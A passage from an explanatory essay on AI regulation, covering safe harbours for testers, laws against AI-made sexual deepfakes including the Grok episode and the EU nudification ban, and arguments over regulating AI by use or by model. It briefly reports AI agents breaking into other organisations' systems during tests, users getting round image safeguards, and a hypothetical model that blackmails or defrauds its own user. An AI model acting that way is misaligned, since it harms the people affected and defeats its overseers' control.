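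In 2025 Longpre and others extended the idea in a paper on how outsiders should report flaws in AI. They called for standard report forms, disclosure programmes with legal protection for testers, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected, since a trick that works on one model often works on others. Each company decides whether to offer such a safe harbour. In July 2026 Pisaniello and colleagues were still recommending that companies consider pledging not to threaten good-faith researchers.

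American researchers also sought help from copyright law. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research into the safety and biases of AI models from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the difficulties researchers described came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the ban. That reasoning fits the interviews. An exemption would have protected researchers against one kind of lawsuit, but it would not have required developers to reopen closed accounts. The next regular review is due in 2027.

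This is much less of a problem with open-weight models, because the developer has no account to close. The licence may still restrict what the researcher does, but the developer is unlikely to know about the tests until the researcher publishes the results.

Criminal law is the main obstacle to some tests, no matter who runs the model. In Britain it is a crime to make a realistic sexual image of a child, even with AI. A developer that checks whether its model will produce one could therefore commit the crime it is trying to prevent. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organisations carry out these tests legally.

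Requiring approval in advance is easier to justify here than it was in Australia, because a successful test creates an image that is illegal in itself, and an exception open to anyone would give offenders an excuse. The Melbourne researchers produced nothing comparable and could keep their matches private. But a list of approved testers leaves out people like them, who found a flaw nobody had asked them to look for.

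Most tests of AI models are closer to the Melbourne case. A fraudulent letter does no harm if the researcher never sends it, so lawmakers could reasonably protect anyone who meets conditions like those in section 172. They could also let testers who do not trust the developer report to a regulator. But the law would not be of much use for models that run on the developer's servers unless it also stopped the developer from closing a tester's account for work that met the conditions.

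## What happened when lawmakers acted against AI-made sexual images?

AI-made sexual images of real people provide direct evidence of how a ban on misusing AI works, while patient records, booters and stolen cars are only analogies. Lawmakers in South Korea, Britain and the United States first punished people who made or shared such images. After the chatbot Grok produced enormous numbers of them in January 2026, lawmakers increasingly targeted the companies that supply the technology.

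### Punishing the people who make and share the pictures

South Korea has made the largest police effort. Its law already punished people who made sexual deepfakes in order to distribute them. In the summer of 2024, journalists exposed groups on the messaging service Telegram where students traded fake nudes of classmates and teachers. That September the National Assembly raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven and removed the need to prove intent to distribute. It also made possessing or watching the images a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison.

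The National Police Agency counted 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021, 180 in 2023 and 1,202 in 2024. In 2024 officers caught 682 suspects, 548 of them teenagers. Just over 100 were under 14, too young for criminal punishment. Between November 2024 and October 2025, roughly the first year under the new law, the police recorded 1,553 cases, and about three in five suspects were teenagers.

These figures don't prove that the pictures became more common, because the offence now covers more conduct, the police began a special crackdown in August 2024, and news coverage probably encouraged victims to come forward. Nor do they suggest that the pictures became rarer. They do show that the police can enforce a ban on misuse against many people when victims see the evidence and often know the offender. By contrast, nobody has reported a conviction for re-identifying data in Britain, Singapore or Japan.

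Offenders who are anonymous or strangers to their victims are harder to catch, even in South Korea. In the best-known case, graduates of Seoul National University circulated fakes of dozens of women, including fellow students. The police dropped the victims' complaints several times because they could not identify who ran the Telegram accounts. A journalist then spent about two years undercover in the chat groups and helped to expose the main offender. In October 2024 a court sentenced him to ten years, which an appeal court later cut to nine. He had committed his crimes before the legislature raised the maximum sentence, so the earlier law already allowed a long sentence, but the police had lacked a way to find him. Since June 2025 Korean police have been able to go undercover in cases with adult victims, and not only in those with child victims. Research on deterrence suggests that this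 change may matter more than the two years added to the maximum sentence.

Britain made it an offence in January 2024 to share an intimate picture without consent, including a fake one. The basic offence carries up to six months in prison, and prosecutors need not prove a motive. The maximum rises to two years if the offender wanted to cause distress or get sexual gratification. In April 2025 a court jailed an Essex man for five years after he posted fake pornographic pictures of about 20 women he knew. The separate offence of making or requesting such a picture took effect only in February 2026, so there is little evidence of its effect.

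In 2025 the United States Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. This includes a "digital forgery", a fake that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague but never shares it does not commit this offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. In April 2026 an Ohio man pleaded guilty in what federal prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Act.

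Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms that carry users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this rule. The rule helps a victim even when nobody can identify the offender. But she has to know that the image exists, and other people may have seen it by the time she asks.

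No government appears to have measured whether these laws made the images rarer. Demand certainly continued after they took effect. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the most popular nudify websites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October 2026. That month, the president of the European Parliament told members that deepfake pornography websites had targeted 60 of them, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026). Neither figure shows a trend, and both might have been higher without the criminal laws.

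### Millions of pictures in eleven days

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave Grok a picture-editing feature on the social network X. A user could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to edit it to show her in a bikini. Grok then posted the result publicly, often where she and her followers would see it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok made on X between 29 December and 8 January. From that sample, it estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in those 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The *New York Times* separately estimated that Grok made at least 1.8 million sexualised pictures of women over nine days. The campaign group counted pictures of people in underwear and swimwear as well as nudes, and it could not tell how many were made from photos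 of people who had not consented. The number of crimes was therefore smaller than 3 million by a large but unknown amount.

The police would have been overwhelmed even if only one in a thousand of the pictures made with Grok was criminal. That would mean about 3,000 offences in 11 days, two and a half times as many as the Korean police recorded in all of 2024. Many of the users were anonymous or lived in a different country from the victim. Some had probably done nothing illegal where they lived, since many laws punished sharing a picture but not making one. It was also unclear who had shared a picture, because the user requested it but Grok's account posted it.

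Musk initially blamed the users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such pictures where they were illegal.

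By then, governments had put pressure on the company itself. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how European Union regulators also opened investigations under data protection law and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. A company that ran the only copy of its model could change within days what every user was able to do, while prosecutors would have needed years to prosecute even a fraction of the offenders.

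*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported in June that Grok still generated sexualised deepfakes of famous women after the change. xAI has also continued to pursue individuals. By October it had begun suing users who, it alleges, got round Grok's protections to make sexual pictures of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). These lawsuits could deter people who thought the company would not look for them, but they depend on xAI noticing the misuse and being able to trace the account.

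The Grok episode exposed a gap in European law. Seck and Maier explain that the Digital Services Act could apply to Grok because X had built it into a platform, but was little use against a separate nudify app. A European directive on violence against women will require every member state to criminalise certain sexual deepfakes from 2027, but only if they are made accessible to the public. The AI Act's existing duty to label deepfakes would not help, because a labelled fake causes the victim much the same humiliation. Euronews (2026) quotes Michael McNamara, who helped steer the new ban through the European Parliament, as saying there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

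### Minnesota's ban and the First Amendment

Minnesota was the first American state to ban nudification technology outright. Its law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, forbids website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic pictures of an identifiable person that show an intimate part not visible in the original photo. AI Challenge Watch's page on the lawsuit *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the penalty as $500,000 per violation. A thousand violations could cost a company $500 million, which gives even a very large developer a strong reason to build safeguards.

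xAI sued five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricted speech on the basis of its content and covered too much lawful expression. A federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months after its passage and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court disagreed and put the law on hold while the case continues. As MPR News reports, xAI told the court that its image tool already had "rigorous protections" against nudified pictures of real people, while the state blamed products like Grok for a "staggering" amount of child sexual abuse material.

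The appeals court has not decided whether the law is constitutional. But the case shows that punishing individuals has a practical advantage in the United States. A law that restricts the tool can also stop people from making lawful pictures, so it is easier to challenge as a restriction on speech than the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which applies to somebody who publishes a particular harmful picture.

### The European ban, clause by clause

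The European Union banned nudification through amendments it was already making to the AI Act to delay and simplify some of its requirements. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Parliament also wanted a ban, and it approved the final package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

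The first clause defines the forbidden material as realistic images, video, audio and similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, if the person has not consented to the material. The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and cover the particular use. For example, a woman who let a colleague photograph her at a party has not consented to a nude version of the photo.

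That definition excludes several kinds of image. Pictures of invented women are left out because they don't show an identifiable person, and cartoons are left out because they aren't realistic. A believable nude of a real person in an absurd setting still counts as realistic, because under the European Union's preamble only the person has to look real. Intimate parts include genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, so a picture of someone in a bikini is usually outside the ban. Seck and Maier made this point about the drafts, and it remains true of the final text. Legislators wrote the law in response to Grok, but it leaves out many of the pictures that caused the outrage. Soares quotes the researcher Silvia Semenzin's example of AI pictures that show Muslim women without their hijabs, which some of them may experience as a serious violation even though the pictures are not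 sexually explicit.

A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It makes an exception where national law recognises a right to handle the material, as it may for police work or for testing whether a system complies.

The next clauses decide who is responsible. A provider, the EU's term for whoever places a system on the market, can break the ban in either of two ways. One is to supply a system whose intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. The other has several parts, all of which must be present:

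- the system's design, training, abilities or interface make the material a reasonably foreseeable result;
- users can reproduce that result, so it is not a one-off accident;
- they can do so without significant technical modification of the system;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safety measures to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that somebody observes or reports.

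A deployer, who puts the system to use, breaks the ban only by using it to make the forbidden material. A fashion company that uses a badly protected image program for lawful work is not responsible as a deployer if the program unexpectedly produces a nude of a model, even if the provider should have installed better filters. But the company is responsible if it deliberately gets around a good filter to make such material.

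A final clause allows ordinary editing of a picture that is already intimate. The ban does not stop someone from brightening the picture or changing its background, but it does prohibit using AI to expose more of the body or change the nature of a sexual act.

| Part of the ban | Whom it applies to | Example | Kind of law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Provider | A website that advertises undressing women without their knowledge | Tool ban |
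| Foreseeable, reproducible result without adequate measures | Provider | A general image editor that undresses a colleague on request | Safeguard mandate |
| Use for the purpose of making the material | Deployer | A business that orders fake nudes of a rival | Act ban |

Legislators needed more than the tool ban because a supplier can deny that its tool has a harmful purpose. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as shown by evidence such as instructions and advertising. The provider of a nudify website could advertise it as a service for couples and tell customers to upload only pictures of people who have agreed. With only the tool ban, the regulator would have to prove that this was a pretence. With the safeguard mandate, it can instead show that the website predictably produces fake nude images of people who have not agreed and that the provider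 does too little to prevent this.

The safeguard mandate would not be enough by itself either. It concerns providers, so it would not cover a business that bought a well-protected system and defeated the protection, though the act ban does. The office worker who makes a picture at home falls outside all three because he is a private individual, but the preamble makes clear that his country can still prosecute him under its criminal law.

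People and organisations can also complain to the authorities or try to enforce the ban directly in court, according to the European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized business.

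That difference makes the fine less effective against the companies most likely to break the ban on purpose. A nudify business with sales of €2 million a year faces a maximum fine of €140,000, which it may accept as a business expense if regulators rarely catch such companies. For a developer the size of Google, 7% of turnover would be many billions. So the fine gives a large general-purpose provider a much stronger reason to add safeguards than it gives a small specialist to close. Removing a specialist's product from the market matters more than fining it.

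### What counts as adequate?

Seck and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe supported the idea of a ban but complained in March that the drafts did not specify which measures would be enough. They accepted that no safeguard can stop every forbidden picture, and argued that companies would therefore interpret the standard in different ways. They wanted the law to make providers explain in detail how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, so that independent experts could check.

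The final text addresses part of this complaint. Its preamble ties adequacy to the state of the art and requires the measures to work "demonstrably" and to allow for foreseeable attempts to get round them. But it sets no success rate. Suppose a filter stops 99 in 100 attempts to undress someone. A user who can try again for free will probably succeed within a few hundred attempts, even if each attempt is independent of the last. A million attempts by different users would produce about 10,000 pictures. The provider could call the filter state of the art, while a regulator could point to the 10,000 pictures, and the text does not settle which of them is right.

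The timing made the uncertainty worse. The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply and will accept comments until 8 January 2027. Until the guidelines are final, companies have to comply with a standard that the Commission is still explaining. One advantage of a vague standard is that regulators can expect more as the technology improves. A list of approved filters would soon be out of date, and a company could install everything on it without checking whether the result worked.

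Consent is even harder to build into a system. The preamble expects a provider whose system is meant for intimate pictures of real people to have a way to collect consent and prove it. A box ticked by the user doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed. A website could ask the woman in the photo to confirm by video that she agrees, but it would then hold her face, her identity and a nude picture together. Seck and Maier warn that such checks could endanger people who are already vulnerable, including sex workers. Semenzin, in Soares's article, worries that victims will have to prove they did not agree, and wants the burden of proof to fall on the person who creates or shares the picture.

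The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch made the best case for judging a provider by its safeguards rather than by every picture its users manage to make. Its paper *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), written during the negotiations, argues that developers cannot rule out jailbreaking altogether, so holding them liable whenever a user succeeded would in effect ban image generators, including useful ones. It proposes instead to ban systems that make the pictures possible "without reasonable safeguards". A provider would have to test its protections regularly, strengthen them when they failed and give users a way to report weaknesses. A provider that did this would not be liable if someone defeated the protections with considerable effort.

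Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann apply the same reasoning to open-weight models. They argue that if someone builds an application on another company's model and removes its protections, that person should be responsible, and the ban should apply to the new application. Otherwise, a developer who published a carefully protected model could be fined for changes it never made and could not reverse. They warn that a ban drawn too broadly could jeopardise the development of open-source AI.

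The final text largely follows this approach. A provider is responsible for results that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification", and the preamble says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, with open-source releases as an example. This is fair to developers, but it leaves unclear how much modification is significant. A hobbyist can steer an open-weight model towards nudity with a small add-on file that somebody else has made. A court could consider either the few minutes it takes to install the file or the training needed to make it.

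The ban may also fail to reach the person who removes the safeguards. If a company removes them to build a nudify website, it becomes the provider of a new system and the ban applies to it, at least on paper. If a man removes them at home for his own use, the AI Act does not apply to him, and the original developer may have done everything required. The approach allocates responsibility sensibly but does not guarantee that anyone will prevent the image from being made.

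### Britain's offence for child abuse tools

Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess, make, adapt, supply or offer a program or file made or adapted to create sexual images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, compared with three for supplying a tool that makes fake intimate images of adults.

An add-on file trained on pictures of a child could fall within the British offence. The police often search a suspect's computer for other reasons, and a tool on the disk may be easier to find and prove than pictures he has deleted. The European ban would not apply to his private possession of the file. The British offence would not normally cover a company that supplied a general-purpose image model, even if users could easily get the model to produce abuse images, but the European safeguard mandate would cover that company.

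A case from before the Act shows the limits of a tool ban. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years for offences that included turning photos of real children into abuse images and selling them. He had used a commercial program for modelling human figures, which artists use lawfully. A ban on purpose-built tools would probably not have stopped him from getting it. British law already prohibited the images, and he was caught after he discussed a commission with an undercover police officer. The tool offence can let the police intervene earlier, but the older ban on the images is still needed to deal with people who misuse ordinary software.

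### Who enforces the European ban?

The AI Act required every member state to name an enforcement authority by 2 August 2025. Soares found that by June 2026 only eight had designated a market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale, and these authorities had limited powers until their national parliaments passed laws. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that the office had the skills to enforce the Act but not yet the legal power. Berdaï also said the measure was "not a strict prohibition", because it depends on a system's purpose and use and does not forbid the technology itself.

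By late November, Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no authority responsible for the ban. Grüne (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens, describes a letter in which 81 members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to investigate from the first day without waiting for complaints, and to take legal action against states that had missed the deadline. Lena Schilling, one of the two members who started the letter, said a ban without enforcement was an empty threat.

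Belgium's government replied that it had chosen a system with several authorities, which took longer to set up. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that the telecoms regulator will probably take the central role and that the government has set aside money for it. But parliament still has to approve the law and has not set a date for the vote.

The lack of national authorities in Austria and Croatia matters less for Grok than for small nudify websites. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission can also act where an AI system is part of a very large platform such as X. It does not need a national authority for either. National authorities generally supervise websites that build on another company's model, so where those authorities are missing, the ban is harder to enforce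 against the operators most determined to resist it.

On the morning the ban began to apply, Mantzarlis and a colleague at Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, checked the ten most-visited nudify websites. Nine were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites' main protection was a box or pop-up where users confirmed that they had consent. To avoid undressing a real woman, the journalists uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture to ten sites. No site rejected the picture because of its content, eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six showed the result for free.

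The test cannot prove that the sites broke the ban, because the woman in it did not exist and the ban does not protect invented people. A site could in theory have recognised that she was invented, though a checkbox could not. Mantzarlis argues that regulators will need either to see how the sites process photos or to have a legal way to test them with real pictures that people have donated. The test also covered only the first day. The sites may close or block European visitors once an authority contacts them, so repeating the test a few months later would give much better evidence.

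The journalists also found that several of the sites relied on companies such as Cloudflare and Google to keep running, and that at least two sent photos to a model labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the label is accurate, the websites are responsible for what they built with Qwen. Whether Alibaba is also responsible depends largely on how much the sites had to change the model. A European authority may struggle to fine an anonymous website owner abroad, but it can locate the companies that host, list or advertise the service.

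The European Commission started with those companies, using the Digital Services Act on the same day to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudify apps from spreading through their services. The police took a similar approach to booters, many of which were back within two days of losing their web addresses. A nudify website removed from search results and app stores may also come back under another name, but its customers will have to look harder for it.

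## What do proposals to regulate AI by its use contain?

The European nudification ban binds both the people who misuse a system and the companies that supply it. Many investors, engineers and academics would rather not bind the suppliers, and argue that the law should regulate the use of AI and not the model. That slogan covers at least three proposals. Some supporters mainly want the state to enforce existing laws against fraud, hacking and discrimination. Others want new duties for organisations that use AI, with heavier duties where more is at stake. Still others argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because the harm depends on what people do with its output.

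### Enforcing the laws that already exist

*Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) argues that existing law covers most of the harm people fear from AI. Perault works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in light rules for developers.

Perault points out that the laws on fraud, unfair trading, antitrust and civil rights contain no exception for AI, so a swindler who uses a chatbot still commits a crime. He would spend public money on enforcing these laws, for example by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI and helping agencies share information. He would accept new laws that address a risk shown by evidence and whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks, including any harm to competition.

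A law with no exception for AI may still have gaps. In Britain, making a fake nude of an adult colleague without sharing it became an offence only in February 2026. Until then, prosecutors could not have charged an office worker for making such a picture, however much money and training they had.

Hacking law has a different problem. It can cover a break-in by an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, but leave prosecutors with nobody to convict. In July 2026, news outlets reported that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Techdirt, a technology news site, reported in August on a US appeals court ruling that when somebody uses such an agent, a person does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law, not the agent. Techdirt's Mike Masnick observes that the hard part is working out which person. The main federal hacking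 offence requires intent. If a user tells an agent to finish a task and it breaks into a computer to do so, perhaps neither the user nor the developer intended the break-in.

Perault's proposal also depends on enforcement, which he describes only briefly. Criminal enforcement of data protection law has been rare. By 2017, according to Phillips and colleagues, the American health privacy rule had led to fewer than two dozen criminal proceedings. They also cite research that European countries seldom use the criminal provisions in their data protection laws. Prosecutors may put more effort into fraud than into privacy, but a government that chose this approach would need to pay for many more investigations than it does now.

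### Duties that grow with what is at stake

The second proposal would give deployers new duties. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes on his blog, would regulate applications in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants obligations to increase with a system's impact, its autonomy and the number of people exposed to it.

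Under such a scheme, a hospital that used a chatbot to write its newsletter might have no special duties. If it used the same chatbot to decide which patients a doctor should see first, it might have to test the chatbot on that task, keep a nurse in charge of the decision and report serious mistakes. The main attraction of this approach is that the hospital knows what it is using the chatbot for, while the developer may not.

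Texas legislators considered a detailed version in early 2025. House Bill 1709 would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI to write risk management plans and impact assessments. The requirement would have applied when a system made a decision that could materially affect a consumer's access to services such as banking, insurance and healthcare, or to opportunities such as jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that legislators proposed the same basic framework in at least a dozen states.

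An impact assessment may be sensible for a bank that lets software refuse loans, but the bill defined a decision so broadly that it also covered many small choices leading up to the final one. For example, a company advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the site's algorithm before posting, because the algorithm chooses who sees the advert and so affects who can apply. It might also have needed an assessment if it had asked a chatbot to help draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the company would have had to rely on a judge to call this reading absurd. They argue that such rules would discourage businesses from trying AI at all, or leave every decision about it to senior managers, even though useful new applications often come from employees experimenting.

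A narrower definition would fix much of this. The bill could have covered only systems that make the final decision or largely determine it, although companies would then argue about what "largely" means. A rule based on use has to list the uses that matter, and a general-purpose model has more of them than any legislature can foresee. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee compared regulating such a model by its applications to a losing game of whack-a-mole. People might use the same model in healthcare one day and space exploration the next.

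Tiers of duties also fail for uses that nobody should attempt, such as designing a pathogen to start an epidemic. Requiring an impact assessment from the person doing it would be pointless. To prevent that use, the law would have to control who can get a model capable of helping, or require the supplier to block the help. Either would be a rule about what the model can do, which regulating AI by its use was supposed to avoid.

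The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to separate regulating the use of AI from regulating its development. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the Act as an example of burdensome regulation by use, while Stoica criticises it for concentrating on how companies build and test their systems. Both descriptions are partly right, because the Act classifies many systems as high-risk based on their intended purpose, but then requires suppliers to show that these systems are accurate and robust before selling them.

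### What a model cannot know

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use a technical argument to reach a similar conclusion. Narayanan is one of the two researchers who re-identified Netflix customers from their film ratings.

The main example in these proposals is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open the attached file. An honest manager could send exactly the same email text. The harm is in the attachment, which the model that writes the email never receives. To stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails of that kind, including honest ones.

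Unlike a jailbreak, this misuse does not require the criminal to defeat any protection, so better refusal training would not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same argument to propaganda. They cite research that true but misleading stories caused far more vaccine hesitancy than false ones. A model that refused to write anything false would still summarise a true story for someone who planned to add the misleading context. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* adds the case of a customer who wants help writing a review. The model cannot distinguish her from a spammer who has never used the product, so the essay supports punishing the people behind fake reviews and leaving model developers alone.

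Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that developers should train models to refuse it. They originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person pictured consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes, because the public would lose much less from that than from blocking all emails.

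Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is useful, but they object to treating it as the main defence. They would put more effort into protections such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

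Their argument is compatible with regulating suppliers, because a company that hosts a model has much more information about a request than the model does, including hundreds of earlier requests from the same account. If a customer has asked for 300 versions of the urgent deadline email, each addressed to an employee of a different company, a human investigator has good reason to be suspicious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, including an open-weight one, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, which would be a safeguard mandate. They also think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones.

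Some of their evidence is also out of date. In 2024 they judged that open-weight models' ability to help people find software vulnerabilities automatically added little risk. The 2026 break-ins involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's own models, not open-weight ones, but they show that AI can now do much more than help a hacker look for weaknesses. Their argument about where to put the defences may still be sound, even as the harm from a failed defence grows.

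The context argument is also weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an advanced system that blackmails or defrauds its own user, who has misused nothing. Such a tendency would probably develop during training. Most users could not detect it, so a rule that applied only to users would give the duty to the people least able to carry it out.

### Hammers, email and prison

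Perault compares an AI model to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer but does not dictate how companies make hammers.

The comparison fits an open-weight model fairly well, because its developer loses control on release, as a manufacturer does when it sells a hammer. It fits a hosted model badly. When a customer asks a hosted image generator for a fake nude, the company makes the picture on its own computers and delivers it. Because the company is involved in every use and could refuse any request, it would have a harder time than a hammer maker explaining why it did nothing.

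Legislators also regulate the design of many products that criminals exploit. The European Union required immobilisers in new cars although theft was already a crime, and the devices greatly reduced car theft. Governments leave the design of hammers unregulated because each hammer lets one person do a limited amount of harm and any safeguard would make it less useful. Safeguards can make AI less useful too, but thousands of offenders can exploit one weakness in an AI system at once, as they did with Grok's picture editor.

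Perault's other example is the internet. American lawmakers put no obligations on the technical protocols behind websites and email, and instead punished people who used them to break the law. This helped the internet grow. But the email protocol originally let senders claim to be anyone, and mail companies have spent decades filtering the resulting spam and fraud. Their filters now work well, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences outside the model, though people who had not designed the protocol bore most of the cost of building them.

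*We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) compares AI to people. Stoica argues that everybody is capable of crime, and that the state punishes those who commit it instead of locking up everyone in advance. He wrote in May 2026, when the Trump administration was reportedly considering tests and approval for new models before their release. He proposes that regulators rely on continuous, independent assessment of how AI behaves in real use. He is executive chairman of Databricks, which sells AI tools to businesses, and of Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes and could benefit from this proposal.

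Requiring a company to test its product before selling it is more like requiring a driving test. Nobody is proposing anything as severe as prison for a model that has done no harm. Stoica cites driving and medicine as examples of well-regulated activities, and both require people to prove their competence first. He accepts testing before release as a baseline, so he disagrees with supporters of model rules mostly about how much weight to give the tests. The comparison between models and people also leaves out one reason why the state can wait for people to offend, which is that most people fear punishment and a court can lock up those who don't. A model can't serve a sentence, so the law must find a person or company to hold responsible.

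Stoica has a better argument about prediction. An AI agent may use tools that did not exist when a regulator approved it, in settings nobody considered. No test can cover every tool and setting, so a certificate could give false confidence. But a test can be useful without covering every misuse. A few minutes of testing Grok's picture editor would probably have shown that it would undress strangers down to a bikini, and xAI could have fixed that before millions of people had access.

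He also proposes that whatever is illegal for a human should be illegal when AI does it or enables it, and that regulation should go no further. Including AI that enables illegal acts makes the rule broader than it looks. A chatbot that writes a swindler's letters arguably enables fraud, so a court that applied the rule literally might hold the developer liable.

### Who pays for the rules?

Supporters of use rules often say that rules on models favour big companies. Perault writes that a large firm can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a startup already struggles to pay for computing power and skilled staff. Howard similarly argues that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable for every harmful use, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create such tools.

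This is a good reason to exempt small developers, which a legislature can do by applying the rules only to developers above a certain size. It is a weaker reason to regulate users instead, because far more companies use AI than build it. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that only five to ten American firms develop the most advanced systems. They illustrate the burden of House Bill 1709 with a small business that is hiring, but they also say the bill exempted business users that counted as small under federal standards. A larger company with no AI specialists would still have had to answer technical questions that they say even expert researchers might be unable to answer.

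The cost of an AI law therefore depends more on its details than on whether it regulates models or uses. Requiring ten developers to briefly disclose test results could cost the economy less than requiring thousands of employers to write an assessment for each new piece of software. Licensing every model would cost much more than a rule that only hospitals and banks had to follow.

### How would a law define a dangerous model?

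A law that regulates only dangerous models has to identify them. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, did so by covering models that took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations to train. Legislators later added a minimum cost of $100 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use rough substitutes for what lawmakers care about, but think the threshold on training computation is becoming a worse one. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. It did better when given more time to reason, but the threshold would not count that computation because it happens after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and programming, yet would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold.

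Even measuring the computation is difficult. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a regulator would have to decide whether to count the repeated work. Developers also use one model to produce training material for another, and the law would have to say whether that computation counts toward the new model's total. If states answered these questions differently, the same model could be classified as dangerous in one state and not in another. Developers would also have a reason to design their training to stay just under the limit.

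A legislature could avoid these questions by naming the dangerous ability itself, such as a strong tendency to deceive people. But researchers disagree about how to measure such tendencies and which of them matter. The rule might also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring the model under regulation. The public depends heavily on developers to look for them.

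These problems are not in themselves a reason to prefer rules on use, which also depend on terms that are hard to define. Texas had as much trouble defining "decision" as California had with computation.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves propose regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample text covers firms that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plan to spend that much in the current one. The law would then apply to a firm's activities as a whole. A small model such as o1-mini would be covered because OpenAI was a large developer.

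They compare AI developers to banks. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, which is why much financial regulation applies to the institution. AI developers similarly keep changing their systems and have to defend them against new attacks. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve each drug separately.

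Some risks also have little to do with the properties of any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method that a developer failed to protect. A developer might hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems, or create a danger by letting a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of biological weapons work with a weaker model that has it. A rule based on examining each model separately could miss all of these risks.

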